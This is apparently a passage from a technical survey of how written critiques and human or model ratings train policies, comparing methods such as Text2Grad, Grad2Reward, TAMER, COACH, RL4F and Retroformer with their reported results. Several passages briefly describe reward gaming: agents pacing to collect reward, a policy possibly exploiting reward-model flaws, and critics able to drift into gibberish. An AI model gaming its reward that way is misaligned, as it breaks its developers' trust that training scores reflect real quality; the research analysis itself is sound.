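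| Generative reward model trained on verdicts | A written assessment for every comparison | Pairs with a preferred reply | No, it ranks replies to one prompt | Right verdicts from wrong critiques |
| The same, also rewarded for overlap with human critiques | About a quarter more time per training step at 7 billion parameters | Preferred replies, and human critiques for part of the data | No, it ranks replies to one prompt | Valid points that the annotator left out earn nothing |

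## How much of a critique one number can keep

Suppose someone asks an assistant when a museum opens on Saturdays and what a ticket costs. The museum opens at 10, and a ticket costs 12 euros. One reply is "It opens at 10." Another is "It opens at 9, and a ticket costs 12 euros." A judge that gives half the marks for each fact scores both replies at 0.5. Its critiques would differ, because the first reply leaves out the price and the second gets the time wrong.

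If the policy's average score on this request is 0.6, both replies have an advantage of −0.1, and the policy gradient applies it to every token. The update lowers the probability of the correct "10" in the first reply, and of both the correct "12" and the wrong "9" in the second. Over many samples these mistakes average out, because replies with the right time and a price get higher scores than replies without them. But the policy needs many attempts to get information that one sentence of critique could have provided.

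Even a score with enough decimal places to encode a whole critique wouldn't help, because the policy gradient uses the score only to scale the update.

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* illustrates the same objection with a cake. The judge likes the ganache and wants far more cherries but writes down only "4/5", so the baker has to bake many more cakes to learn about the cherries. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that some feedback, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", has no obvious score.

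The 2026 survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* arranges training methods on a "compression spectrum", from those that keep full critiques to those that reduce them to a single number. Several methods in between assign numbers to parts of a reply.

### Rewards for parts of a reply

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, keep the score for the whole reply and add smaller rewards inside it. In their method, RELC, a second language model reads a description of the task, a few examples, the policy's output and, optionally, the score. It then picks out good and bad spans, which are stretches of the output. In a task that calls for positive sentiment, each token in a positive span gets +1, each token in a negative span −1, and every other token 0. The reward for token $t$ is

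$$r_t=w_1\,r_t^{\text{score}}+w_2\,r_t^{\text{span}}$$

where the ordinary score arrives only at the last token. With $w_1=1$, they set $w_2$ to 0.2 for sentiment, 0.5 for avoiding toxic text and 0.1 for summaries. PPO then trains the policy as usual.

Text2Grad drops the overall score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, first have GPT-4o reason about a reply, write a critique and list the good and poor spans that the critique supports. They fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples, so that it writes a critique and a span list in one pass. During training, this model assesses each sampled reply, and its span list gives every token a reward $\delta_t$ of +1, −1 or 0. Leaving out the KL penalty and the value function, the update is proportional to

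$$\sum_t\delta_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In the museum example, the "9" would get −1 and the "12 euros" +1, so the update corrects the time without discouraging the price. The incomplete reply is harder to handle because a missing price has no tokens to mark. The same problem appears in a *Text2Grad* example, where the critique is that a summary omits a character's fear of rejection, but the spans marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which are in the summary. The formula also sums over tokens, so a correct fact stated in ten tokens gets more reward than the same fact stated in two. Both problems affect RELC less because its overall score can penalize omissions and padding.

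Grad2Reward needs no span labels. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, start with a judge that answers True or False to one criterion $c$ of a rubric. They then estimate how much each token contributed to that verdict $z$. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, the vector that represents it inside the judge. One backward pass through the judge gives

$$b_t=e_t^\top\,\nabla_{e_t}\log p_{\text{judge}}(z\mid x,y,c)$$

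To first order, this is how much the log-probability of the verdict would fall if the token's embedding were zero. A softmax turns these values into shares of the reply's reward:

$$r_t=r(x,y)\,\frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(b_k/\tau)}$$

A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the reward on fewer tokens. A version of GRPO then compares the reward still to come at each token instead of one score per reply. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy, so the method needs no stronger model.

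The tokens' shares add up to one, so Grad2Reward redistributes the reward without changing the total. If a reply fails a criterion, the total for that criterion is zero, so every token receives zero reward for it. The method can therefore locate the tokens that earned credit, but it can locate a fault only if the rubric has a criterion with a negative weight, such as one for dangerous advice.

The table compares each method with training on one score per reply, using PPO for RELC and Text2Grad and GRPO for Grad2Reward.

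| Method | Task | Policy | Measure | One score | Rewards for parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELC | Positive continuations of negative prompts | GPT-2 large | Share that are positive | 43.1% | 59.1% |
| RELC | Avoiding toxic text | GPT-2 large | Chance of a toxic text in 25 tries (lower is better) | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| RELC | Avoiding toxic text | Llama 2, marking its own spans | The same | 12.5% | 3.7% |
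| Text2Grad | Summaries of Reddit posts | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | ROUGE-L, overlap with human summaries | 0.262 | 0.291 |
| Text2Grad | Python programming | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Solved at first attempt, average of four tests | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Text2Grad | Open questions | Llama 3, 8 billion | AlpacaEval 2.0 score | 32.4 | 34.7 |
| Grad2Reward | Health questions | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | HealthBench score | 39.5 | 44.5 |
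| Grad2Reward | Health questions | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | HealthBench score | 47.8 | 51.1 |

The PPO figures for GPT-2 come from earlier work, so those two rows don't compare matched runs. But RELC also did better in the learning curves from Cao and colleagues' own runs. Results on summarisation were more mixed. RELC raised the score given by a human-preference model from 3.25 to 3.88, but a model of the same kind had supplied the training reward, and ROUGE-L fell from 22.1 to 20.2. Human raters who judged 200 samples still rated RELC's summaries above PPO's for coverage, coherence and factuality.

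Text2Grad reports a gain of 6.7 ROUGE-L points over PPO in its text, but its table shows a gain of 2.9. Grad2Reward beat GRPO on all four of its datasets with all three policies, by 2.0 to 3.5 points on average. On two medical datasets, it matched GRPO's results in a little over half as many training steps.

Control experiments help explain these gains. When Cao and colleagues put the span rewards on random tokens, at the same rate as the real ones, the advantage over PPO disappeared. When GPT-4o marked spans for Text2Grad without first writing out its reasoning, programming accuracy was 59.2%, below both PPO and the untrained model's 61.1%. Labelling about 70% of the tokens instead of 30% cut ROUGE-L to 0.196.

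For Grad2Reward, Zhang and colleagues also tried dividing the reward among tokens according to the size of each token's gradient, ignoring its direction. With the smallest policy, the two versions of this averaged 41.3 and 41.9 over the four datasets, against 41.7 for plain GRPO and 44.6 for the full method. (Both look far better than GRPO in the paper's ablation table, but its GRPO row repeats the untrained model's scores.) So spreading a reward over tokens helps when the right tokens get the reward, but inaccurate labels can do worse than a single score.

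### Training on the words

Even a reward for every token doesn't convey what was wrong with a token or what should replace it. Luo and colleagues therefore train on the feedback text itself. Their feedback-conditional policy takes the request $x$ and a comment $c$ as input, and learns to produce a reply that would receive that comment.

In the first stage, the starting policy writes replies and another model comments on them. The policy then learns, by ordinary next-token prediction, to reproduce each reply given the request and the comment. Bad replies are useful too, since they are paired with negative comments. In the second stage, the policy writes replies with praise in the prompt, gets new comments on them, and trains on these replies and comments. After training, its prompt always includes praise.

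With perfect training on the first batch of data, Bayes's rule gives

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)$$

where $p(c\mid x,y)$ is the probability that reply $y$ draws comment $c$. This is the same as the optimal KL-regularized policy with a reward of $\log p(c\mid x,y)$ and $\alpha=1$. For any particular comment, then, the method still has a scalar reward, although nobody has to compute it. The gain is that one network learns the answer for every comment at once.

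If the comment "correct and complete" has a probability of 0.8 for reply A in the running example, 0.2 for B, 0.05 for C and 1.0 for D, conditioning on it gives the four replies probabilities of 68%, 23%, 4% and 6%. The probability of D, the wrong reply that contains praise of itself, nearly triples from 2%. Keeping the words of the critique therefore doesn't protect the policy from a critic that mistakes D for a correct reply.

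In the main test, GPT-5-nano gave each reply both a comment and a score, so GRPO could train on scores from the same source as the comments. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, averaged 27.0% on five mathematics tests before training. GRPO raised this to 38.4%, and feedback-conditional training raised it to 38.7%. On three general reasoning tests, the feedback-conditional policy got 47.8% and the best scalar method got 47.5%. Both differences are small enough to count as ties. The feedback-conditional method also used scalars, because Luo and colleagues used the scores to decide which comments counted as praise and chose one correct and one incorrect reply per question for the first stage.

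GRPO ended with higher scores from GPT-5-nano than Luo and colleagues' policy, at about the same accuracy. They take this as a sign that their policy avoids reward hacking. They may be right, but with accuracy so close, the test shows no harm from GRPO's higher scores.

The policy learns what the comments mean. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, its accuracy was 68.5% with a fully positive comment in the prompt and 17.1% with a fully negative one. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones. Feedback can also push the policy in an unwanted direction. When the comments included praise for conciseness, replies became shorter, earned more of that praise and became shorter still, until Luo and colleagues removed comments about length.

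*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) improves one piece of text, such as a prompt, a drawing's code or the written formula of a molecule, without changing the policy's weights. A language model proposes a new version from the current best one and all the feedback so far. An evaluator compares the two and returns a preference and an explanation. The new version replaces the old one only if the evaluator prefers it, but the explanation goes into the feedback history either way.

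In their main test, the method designed molecules to bind to six proteins, with a score that combined predicted binding and drug-likeness:

| Method | Average score over six proteins |
|---|---|
| Feedback Descent, full explanations | 9.91 |
| REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method | 8.90 |
| Feedback Descent, preferences only | 8.17 |
| Independent attempts, no feedback | 8.13 |
| Feedback Descent, explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

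The preference alone barely improved on independent attempts, and explanations of the wrong molecules gave worse results than no feedback. Stanford AI Lab also reports that REINVENT needed 3.8 times as many simulated binding tests as Feedback Descent.

The gap of 1.74 between full explanations and preferences probably overstates the typical benefit. Nearly half of it comes from one protein, ADRB1, where full explanations scored 10.62 and preferences scored 5.86. On the other five proteins, the gap averages 1.14. The explanations also contained chemical measurements and comparisons with known drugs, which the preferences lacked, so the test measures the value of that extra information as well as of putting feedback in words. The language model's weights never change, so the model itself is no better at designing the next molecule.

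### The same critique as a number, as categories and as words

A fairer comparison gives each method the same critiques and changes only their form. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on eight simulated control tasks, such as parking a car or putting a lid on a box. The policies learned from a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality.

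For every recorded action, a program writes a label in three parts: how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. A small language model, the captioner, learns to predict the label from the situation and the action. The researchers then freeze it and train the policy to copy the expert's actions, with an extra loss of

$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ L(\text{policy's action})-L(\text{expert's action})\big)$$

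Here $L$ is the captioner's cross-entropy on the expert's label. A penalty applies when the policy's action makes that label less likely than the expert's action does. The captioner is differentiable, so the gradient passes through it to the policy's action and gives a direction for changing that action.

The researchers also trained versions that reduced the label to one category for each part, or to a scalar reward with a similar loss. The table gives success rates for simple feedforward policies:

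| Task | No critique | One number | Three categories | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | 54.8% | 63.6% | 82.0% | 80.4% |
| Pushing two blocks to targets | 34.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 47.2% |
| Hammering a nail | 96.0% | 90.0% | 75.6% | 99.2% |
| Parking a car | 96.4% | 96.8% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 71.8% | 73.3% | 74.2% | 79.2% |

Critiques in words gave better results than a single number on seven tasks and the same result on parking. On average, the number gave only about a fifth of the improvement that words did. With diffusion policies, which build an action by removing noise in steps, the number gave no improvement. The averages were 79.1% without critiques, 78.0% with a number and 82.6% with words. Results on individual tasks varied a lot between the five training runs, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one task.

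On the box task, keeping the three parts separate was enough, and natural language added nothing. The same could be true of a rubric if the policy receives each mark separately instead of a weighted mean. But on the hammering task, categories did worse than no critique at all, so separate marks aren't a dependable substitute for words either.

These labels were unusually good because the program used rules designed for each task, based on measures such as the distance between the gripper and an object. When o4-mini wrote the labels for the box task instead, success with words fell to 55.2%, about the same as with no critique and below the 63.6% reached with a single number derived from the program's labels. o4-mini and the program agreed on how the movement should change in only 18.8% of cases. A larger captioner raised success to 61.6%, still below the single number's result. Yang and colleagues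 attribute the poor results partly to errors in the labels and partly to wordy, varied text that a small captioner can't model well. With a diffusion policy and the larger captioner, however, o4-mini's labels did slightly better than the program's, at 71.2% against 69.2%.

### When one number is enough

The main argument for scalars is that people know how to work with them. The average of five judges' scores for a reply is steadier than any one score, whereas critiques such as "too long" and "too short" can't be averaged. A developer can also subtract a baseline from a score, compare this week's policy with last week's, and check on new data whether higher scores still go with better replies. Policy gradient estimates are correct on average for any scalar reward, and the KL-regularized problem has an exact solution. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that optimization with text feedback has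 no comparable guarantee of convergence.

The methods above also eventually turn critiques into numbers. Text2Grad turns them into +1 and −1, Feedback Descent selects by a yes/no preference, and the language-critique policies minimize a cross-entropy. The methods differ in how much of the critique can affect the update before that happens.

One number can keep all the relevant information in a critique when all that matters is whether an answer is right. Luo and colleagues prove this for their method. If every correct reply receives the positive comment and no wrong reply does, conditioning on that comment gives a policy that also maximizes a reward of 1 for correct replies and 0 for wrong ones. In the running example, if A and B count as correct, their probabilities become 43% and 57%, and those of C and D fall to zero. Given this result, one would expect the tie with GRPO on mathematics.

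A number is also enough when attempts are quick, because the policy can learn by repetition what it would have learned at once from a critique. The case for written critiques is stronger for research agents, whose runs take 5 to 30 minutes each, according to Stanford AI Lab. Writing a critique adds little to the time such a run takes, and a long run can go wrong in many places.

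## Training small reinforcement learners on the reward

A person watching a program play a simple video game can give it about a thousand ratings in 15 minutes. That may be enough to train a small policy, because its attempts are quick and each update takes little compute. A small model can also advise a large language model whose weights stay fixed, so that training changes only the advice.

### TAMER: take the action the trainer would rate highest

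W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2009. A trainer watches an agent act and gives it numbers, higher for better behaviour. As Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) explain in *Deep TAMER*, the rest is ordinary supervised learning. The agent fits a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's rating of action $a$ in situation $s$, and then always takes the action with the highest prediction:

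$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\hat H(s,a)$$

This rule ignores future ratings, which avoids a problem with maximizing their sum. Suppose a trainer gives an agent +1 for each step towards a goal and nothing for a step back. An agent that maximizes the total can pace between two squares forever and collect +1 on every second step. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite earlier work in which such "positive reward cycles" often led to unintended behaviour. TAMER's agent doesn't pace, because on each square the step forward has the higher predicted rating. However, the trainer has to plan ahead and give a low rating to an action that looks good now but causes trouble later.

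Potential-based reward shaping avoids the cycle in another way. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the task's own reward, where $\Phi$ scores each situation, $s$ and $s'$ are the current and next situations, and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. With $\gamma=1$, a step back subtracts exactly what the step forward added. This extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if $\Phi$ stays fixed, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A model of a trainer's ratings keeps changing during training, so this guarantee alone doesn't apply to it.

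An agent following TAMER's rule can also get stuck on one action. If the agent in the running example starts with predictions of zero and happens to try C first, a score of 0.4 is enough to make it repeat C forever. A trainer can prevent this by giving C a negative rating.

Ratings arrive late, since a person needs time to react, so the agent has to work out which actions each one was for. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ between times $t^s$ and $t^e$, and a rating $h$ arrives at time $t^f$. Deep TAMER, the version by Warnell and colleagues, weights the pair by the probability that the rating refers to that action:

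$$w=\int_{t^f-t^e}^{t^f-t^s}f_{\text{delay}}(t)\,dt,\qquad \ell=w\,\big(\hat H(s,a)-h\big)^2$$

Here $f_{\text{delay}}$ is an assumed distribution of delays, uniform between 0.2 and 4 seconds. The game runs at about 20 steps a second, so each rating applies to about 76 recent actions, each with a weight of about 1.3%. Most of those actions had nothing to do with the rating, but least squares averages over many ratings, so an action regularly followed by good ratings ends up with a high prediction.

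The original TAMER fits only the weighted sum of the predictions in the window to the rating, so one action's prediction can be high and another's low. Deep TAMER moves the prediction for every action in the window towards the rating.

### Fifteen minutes of Atari bowling

Warnell and colleagues tested their method on the Atari game Bowling, where an agent sees only the screen and chooses between doing nothing, up, down and bowl. The input is two frames with 51,200 pixel values in all, far too many for a network to learn from with only a thousand ratings. So they first trained an encoder, without ratings, on frames from random play. It compresses the frames into 100 numbers, from which a second network can reconstruct them. The encoder's 76,035 parameters then stay fixed, and the ratings train only a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units and about 2,000 parameters.

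The agent also stores every rating and learns from it repeatedly. It updates from the stored ratings every 10 steps, while a new rating arrives about every 25 steps.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. The agents' average score passed the trainers' own average after about 7 minutes and an expert player's score by the end. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers, and the other three played about as well. Two standard deep reinforcement-learning methods learned nothing useful in the same time. Warnell and colleagues report that such methods reach only 35 to 70 points out of 270 even after days of training. Nine other people used the original TAMER with a linear model, and it also failed.

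Recognizing a good throw is easier than making one, so a trainer can produce an agent that plays better than they do. But Bowling suits the method unusually well, because the pins fall within seconds of the throw and the trainer already knows the result when giving the rating. Trainers waited for that result, typically rating 2 to 4 seconds after the action that mattered. When Warnell and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution of delays with one that favoured shorter delays, the agents did worse. A four-second window would miss the mistake in a game where mistakes show only after a minute. They tested only Bowling, and each trainer's own score came from just two games.

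### Ratings that depend on how well the agent already does

TAMER assumes that a trainer would give the same action the same rating at any point in training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares, rating each step from −50 to 50. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round it behaved passably for everyone, so all the workers saw the same first step.

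| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers who had seen worse behavior praised the same action that other workers criticized. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that a rating resembles an advantage. But when a dog repeats its usual passable step, that step has an advantage of zero, and it got the lowest average rating. Perhaps the workers were annoyed that the dog hadn't improved. Ratings clearly depend on the policy, but this test doesn't show that they equal advantages.

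If a rating does equal an advantage, it can go straight into the policy gradient. This is the update in COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans):

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,f_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $f_t$ is the rating, and the trainer replaces the baseline or critic. If the average rating is the action's long-term value minus some baseline, the policy converges to a local optimum. The trainer can't look inside the agent, so they have to judge its usual behaviour by watching it.

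The four replies show how the two methods differ. Suppose a trainer knows the replies' true qualities and rates by advantage. While the agent's policy is always to give C, the trainer rates reply B +0.6 and a first try of A +1.0. As the agent adopts A, A's advantage shrinks, and the trainer rates it lower, say +0.1 each of the next nine times. TAMER averages A's ten ratings to 0.19, below the 0.6 it still predicts for B, so it switches back to B. In COACH, even a rating of 0.1 makes A slightly more probable.

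To handle delay, COACH keeps a running total of recent gradients, called an eligibility trace:

$$e\leftarrow\lambda e+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_{t-d}\mid s_{t-d}),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,f_t\,e$$

The delay $d$ allows for the trainer's reaction time, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly older actions lose credit. MacGlashan and colleagues used this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. Its policy was a linear function of simple colour features, with roughly 200 parameters judging by the layer sizes. The trainer held a game controller with buttons for −1, +1 and +4. For −1 and +1, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so credit faded within a second or two. For +4 it was 0.9999, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence, and an action two minutes earlier still got about 70% of full credit.

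The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In three of them it reacted to a ball, for example by following it or backing away from it. The other two combined simpler skills. To teach the robot to drive to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then led it to the cylinder with the ball and pressed +4. Afterwards the robot drove there without the ball.

TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed to learn either combined one. MacGlashan and colleagues also built a case where TAMER reliably unlearned a correct action. They rewarded the robot many times for staying still when it saw the ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave this a single, weaker reward, and the robot then moved forward because the weaker reward had lowered TAMER's predicted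 reward for staying still.

The setup of this comparison favours COACH. The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and deliberately used training strategies that COACH can exploit but TAMER can't, such as giving less praise as the robot improves. The paper also reports only demonstrations, with no success rates and no tests with untrained users.

### A language model as the trainer

Few people will give more than a few thousand ratings, but a language model can judge many more situations before training starts. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare pairs of observations and choose the one that showed more progress towards a goal, or neither. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to these choices, counting a tie as half a vote for each observation. They then trained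 an ordinary reinforcement learner on this reward instead of the task's own, and the finished agent doesn't need the language model.

The experiments covered difficult web-page tasks (MiniWob-Hard), the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and simulated robot control (MetaWorld). Llama 3 judged text and PaliGemma judged images. Of the four ways tested to get a reward from a model, only asking for comparisons worked on all four sets of tasks. Asking for a score directly did nearly as well on the web tasks but much worse on NetHack. Rewards that the model wrote as code depended on the program having access to convenient features of the game. Rewards based on the similarity between an observation and a description of the goal did worst.

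Klissarov and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose the actions directly, with more elaborate prompts. GPT-4o matched the small learner only on the web tasks. One possible reason is that the models lacked knowledge of how these environments work. Given an action and two possible next observations, one real and one random, a language model often failed to pick the real one. It did better at this on Wordle, but GPT-4o still played Wordle badly, so there must be other causes too. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well act better.

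The learned reward also helped when the environment's reward was delayed. In a small grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and the environment gives a reward of 1 only at the end. The reward learned from comparisons also rose when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door, so the agent needed only a fraction of the usual number of steps to learn. This benefit depends on the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues asked the model about progress and showed it observations from the middle of runs as well as from the end.

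### When the small agent is a language model

A policy of 2,000 parameters can't write text. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) studied the smallest policies that can, using five language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They trained each model separately on children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia text, which made fifteen combinations. For each combination, they trained the model by imitation, fitted a reward model and then ran PPO. The reward model learned to prefer real passages to damaged ones, which were cut off mid-sentence, put in the wrong order or taken from a different text.

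Three technical faults can ruin such a run:

- With a common software library, the weights that PPO was supposed to train were silently frozen. The run finished normally, but the policy never changed.
- In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, 16-bit arithmetic could push the ratio of new to old probabilities above a million. Using 32-bit numbers fixed this.
- Extreme rewards could drive the policy into producing nonsense. Haque and colleagues clipped the rewards, skipped batches with an average ratio above 5, and restored the last good weights whenever a calculation failed.

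With these repairs, all fifteen runs finished. The reward rose significantly in three, fell significantly in one and showed no clear change in eleven. The two largest gains were on children's stories, where the new policy beat the old one in about 60% of comparisons. These win rates are estimates from the reward model's scores, and no person compared the texts. One of the three gains is weak evidence, since its 95% interval (0.04 to 0.50) nearly includes zero and fifteen tests are likely to produce an occasional significant result by chance.

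Haque and colleagues suggest that PPO needs a policy that is already fluent, with a perplexity below 20 before reinforcement learning. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) All three significant gains came from policies below this limit. But of the eight combinations below it, the three on news articles had no gain at all, so fluency may be necessary but isn't enough. The limit of 20 also comes from the same fifteen runs it is meant to explain.

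In one of the successful combinations, a 360-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, the reward rose while overlap with the reference text fell by about a third. The lower overlap could be harmless variety, or the policy could have learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model.

### RL4F: a small critic for GPT-3

When the agent is a large model behind a company's interface, nobody outside can train its weights. A small model can still change what goes into the prompt. Let the large model produce a first answer $\hat y$ to a task $x$. A small critic $\pi_\omega$, with parameters $\omega$, writes a critique $c$, and the large model $M$ revises its answer. The policy gradient for the critic is

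$$\nabla J(\omega)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_\omega}\big[\,r\big(M(x,\hat y,c)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\omega(c\mid x,\hat y)\,\big]$$

The large model appears only inside the reward, so it counts as part of the environment, like the pins in Bowling.

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) built this system in *RL4F*. Their critic was T5-large, with 770 million parameters, and the large model was a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They trained the critic first to imitate existing critiques and then with PPO, rewarding it according to how close GPT-3's revised answer was to a reference answer. The experiment used no ratings, but a rating of the revised answer could serve as the reward instead.

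The experiments covered three tasks: planning everyday activities (such as putting soap in a dishwasher), summarizing a passage to answer a question, and alphabetizing words. The ROUGE-L scores in the table measure overlap with a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Critique given to GPT-3 | Plans (ROUGE-L) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the answer" every time | 15.5 | 50.9 | 65.9% |
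| From the critic after imitation only | 18.5 | 50.7 | 38.9% |
| From the critic after PPO (RL4F) | 21.3 | 52.6 | 66.1% |
| From the dataset (human-written for plans and summaries) | 39.1 | 55.8 | 75.9% |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the critic. In the sorting task, GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of lists correctly on the first attempt, and the critic trained only by imitation lowered this to 38.9%. That critic had learned from artificial errors unlike GPT-3's own. Training the critic with PPO on GPT-3's actual behaviour raised accuracy by 27 points.

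The gain over a fixed instruction, "Improve the answer", is much smaller. On sorting it is 0.2 points, or two lists out of a thousand. RL4F closed about a quarter of the gap between the fixed instruction and human critiques on plans, and about a third on summaries. RL4F did have an advantage when GPT-3 revised its answers repeatedly. The critic could mark a list as correct, and its critiques led to up to seven further corrections, while the fixed instruction sometimes made GPT-3 scramble a list that was already correct.

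The reward depends only on the final answer, so the critic could learn to write gibberish that improves the answer. Akyürek and colleagues found that most of its critiques were readable, but the method's only safeguard against gibberish is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

### Retroformer: a reward for useful reflections

In a method called Reflexion, an agent that fails a task can try again after reading a language model's short reflection on what went wrong. But an untrained model's reflections are often useless. In one example, the agent answered a question about a single series by naming two, and the model wrote that it should repeat the same searches.

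Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, trained the model that writes the reflections. If the agent scores $G_i$ on attempt $i$ and $G_{i+1}$ on the next, the reflection $y$ written in between earns

$$r(x,y)=G_{i+1}-G_i$$

The score $G_i$ is already fixed when the model writes the reflection, so it works as a baseline to subtract. The agent always chose its most likely output, which made it more likely that a change in score came from the reflection and not from chance.

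The reflection writer had 7 billion parameters, but training changed only the 0.53 or 2.25 million parameters added to it. For each failed attempt, Yao and colleagues sampled two reflections, let the agent retry with each, and preferred the one that led to the higher score. They fitted a reward model to these preferences and trained the writer against it with PPO. They used 3,383 reflections for HotPotQA (questions that require searching Wikipedia), 523 for ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) and 267 for WebShop (buying a product that fits a description).

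The table gives success rates, with the 2.25-million-parameter version in the last column.

| Task | Large model | One attempt | Four retries, untrained reflections | Four retries, Retroformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | GPT-3 | 34% | 50% | 54% |
| HotPotQA | GPT-4 | 40% | 52% | 54% |
| ALFWorld | GPT-3 | 62.7% | 84.3% | 100% |
| ALFWorld | GPT-4 | 77.6% | 85.1% | 100% |
| WebShop | GPT-3 | 33% | 35% | 36% |
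| WebShop | GPT-4 | 42% | 44% | 46% |

The gains given in the paper's introduction are larger, at 18, 36 and 4 points. These are close to the improvements over a single attempt, which include the benefit of retrying. Compared with untrained reflections, trained ones gave a large improvement only on ALFWorld, where it came almost at once. After one retry, GPT-3 succeeded in 97.8% of tasks with trained reflections and 76.9% with untrained ones. On HotPotQA and WebShop, which had 100 test tasks each, the differences after four retries are one to four tasks.

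Yao and colleagues also trained a model of the same kind, with the same number of trainable parameters, to act by itself. It reached 27% on HotPotQA, 59.7% on ALFWorld and 30% on WebShop, below GPT-3's results on a single attempt. The small model was therefore more useful as an adviser than as an agent, although the reinforcement-learning method they used here was designed for continuous movements and suits text poorly.

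Using Retroformer requires detecting that an attempt failed and being allowed to try again, which is easy in a simulation but harder with a real purchase. RL4F and Retroformer also used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Their results don't show whether a small adviser would help a current model, which may already avoid the mistakes that the adviser learned to point out.

### Choosing a saved prompt or memory

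A small learner can also choose from a list of prompts, worked examples or notes on earlier attempts. It can use TAMER's rule, with the items as the actions. The learner fits a prediction $\hat H(x,m)$ of the reward when the large model gets task $x$ together with item $m$, and picks the item with the highest prediction. This is a contextual bandit, a reinforcement-learning problem in which each choice earns its reward at once and doesn't affect later situations, so the greedy rule doesn't need to consider long-term consequences. The learner still has to try other items now and then, or it may never discover a better one.

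Yao and colleagues use a learner of this kind during testing. The writer produces several reflections for each failure, the reward model scores them, and the agent gets only the highest-scoring one. They suggest training an agent's memory in the same way but don't try it.

Giving a model poorly chosen critiques from memory can make its answers worse. Akyürek and colleagues also tried giving GPT-3 stored critiques of earlier answers, selected by the words they shared with the new task. This lowered the share of correctly sorted lists from 63.7% to 57.8%.

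The number of attempts a bandit needs depends mostly on how much the options' success rates differ. Suppose one prompt succeeds 50% of the time and another 54%, as with untrained and trained reflections on HotPotQA with GPT-3. A designer needs about 2,400 attempts with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the success rates are 84% and 100%, as on ALFWorld, about 40 attempts with each prompt are enough.

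### Language Feedback Models: a small judge and imitation

A small model can also learn to judge a policy's steps, and the policy can then learn from these judgements without a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 text descriptions of 20-step stretches of an agent's attempts and asked which steps had helped. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to reproduce these answers for single steps. They then ran the policy, another model of the same size, and trained it to imitate those of its own steps that the feedback model had judged helpful.

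This is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. Leaving aside the human demonstrations that it also trains on, the first imitation step on approved actions is proportional to

$$\sum_t \mathbf{1}[\text{approved}]\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

which is the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for approved actions, 0 for all others and no baseline. After that the methods diverge. Imitation keeps training on the same actions although the policy has changed, and it never directly lowers the probability of a bad action. In return it is stable and needs no value function, ratios or clipping.

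The table shows the share of tasks completed in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simple experiments in a text simulation) and Touchdown (following directions through Google Street View).

| Training data | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
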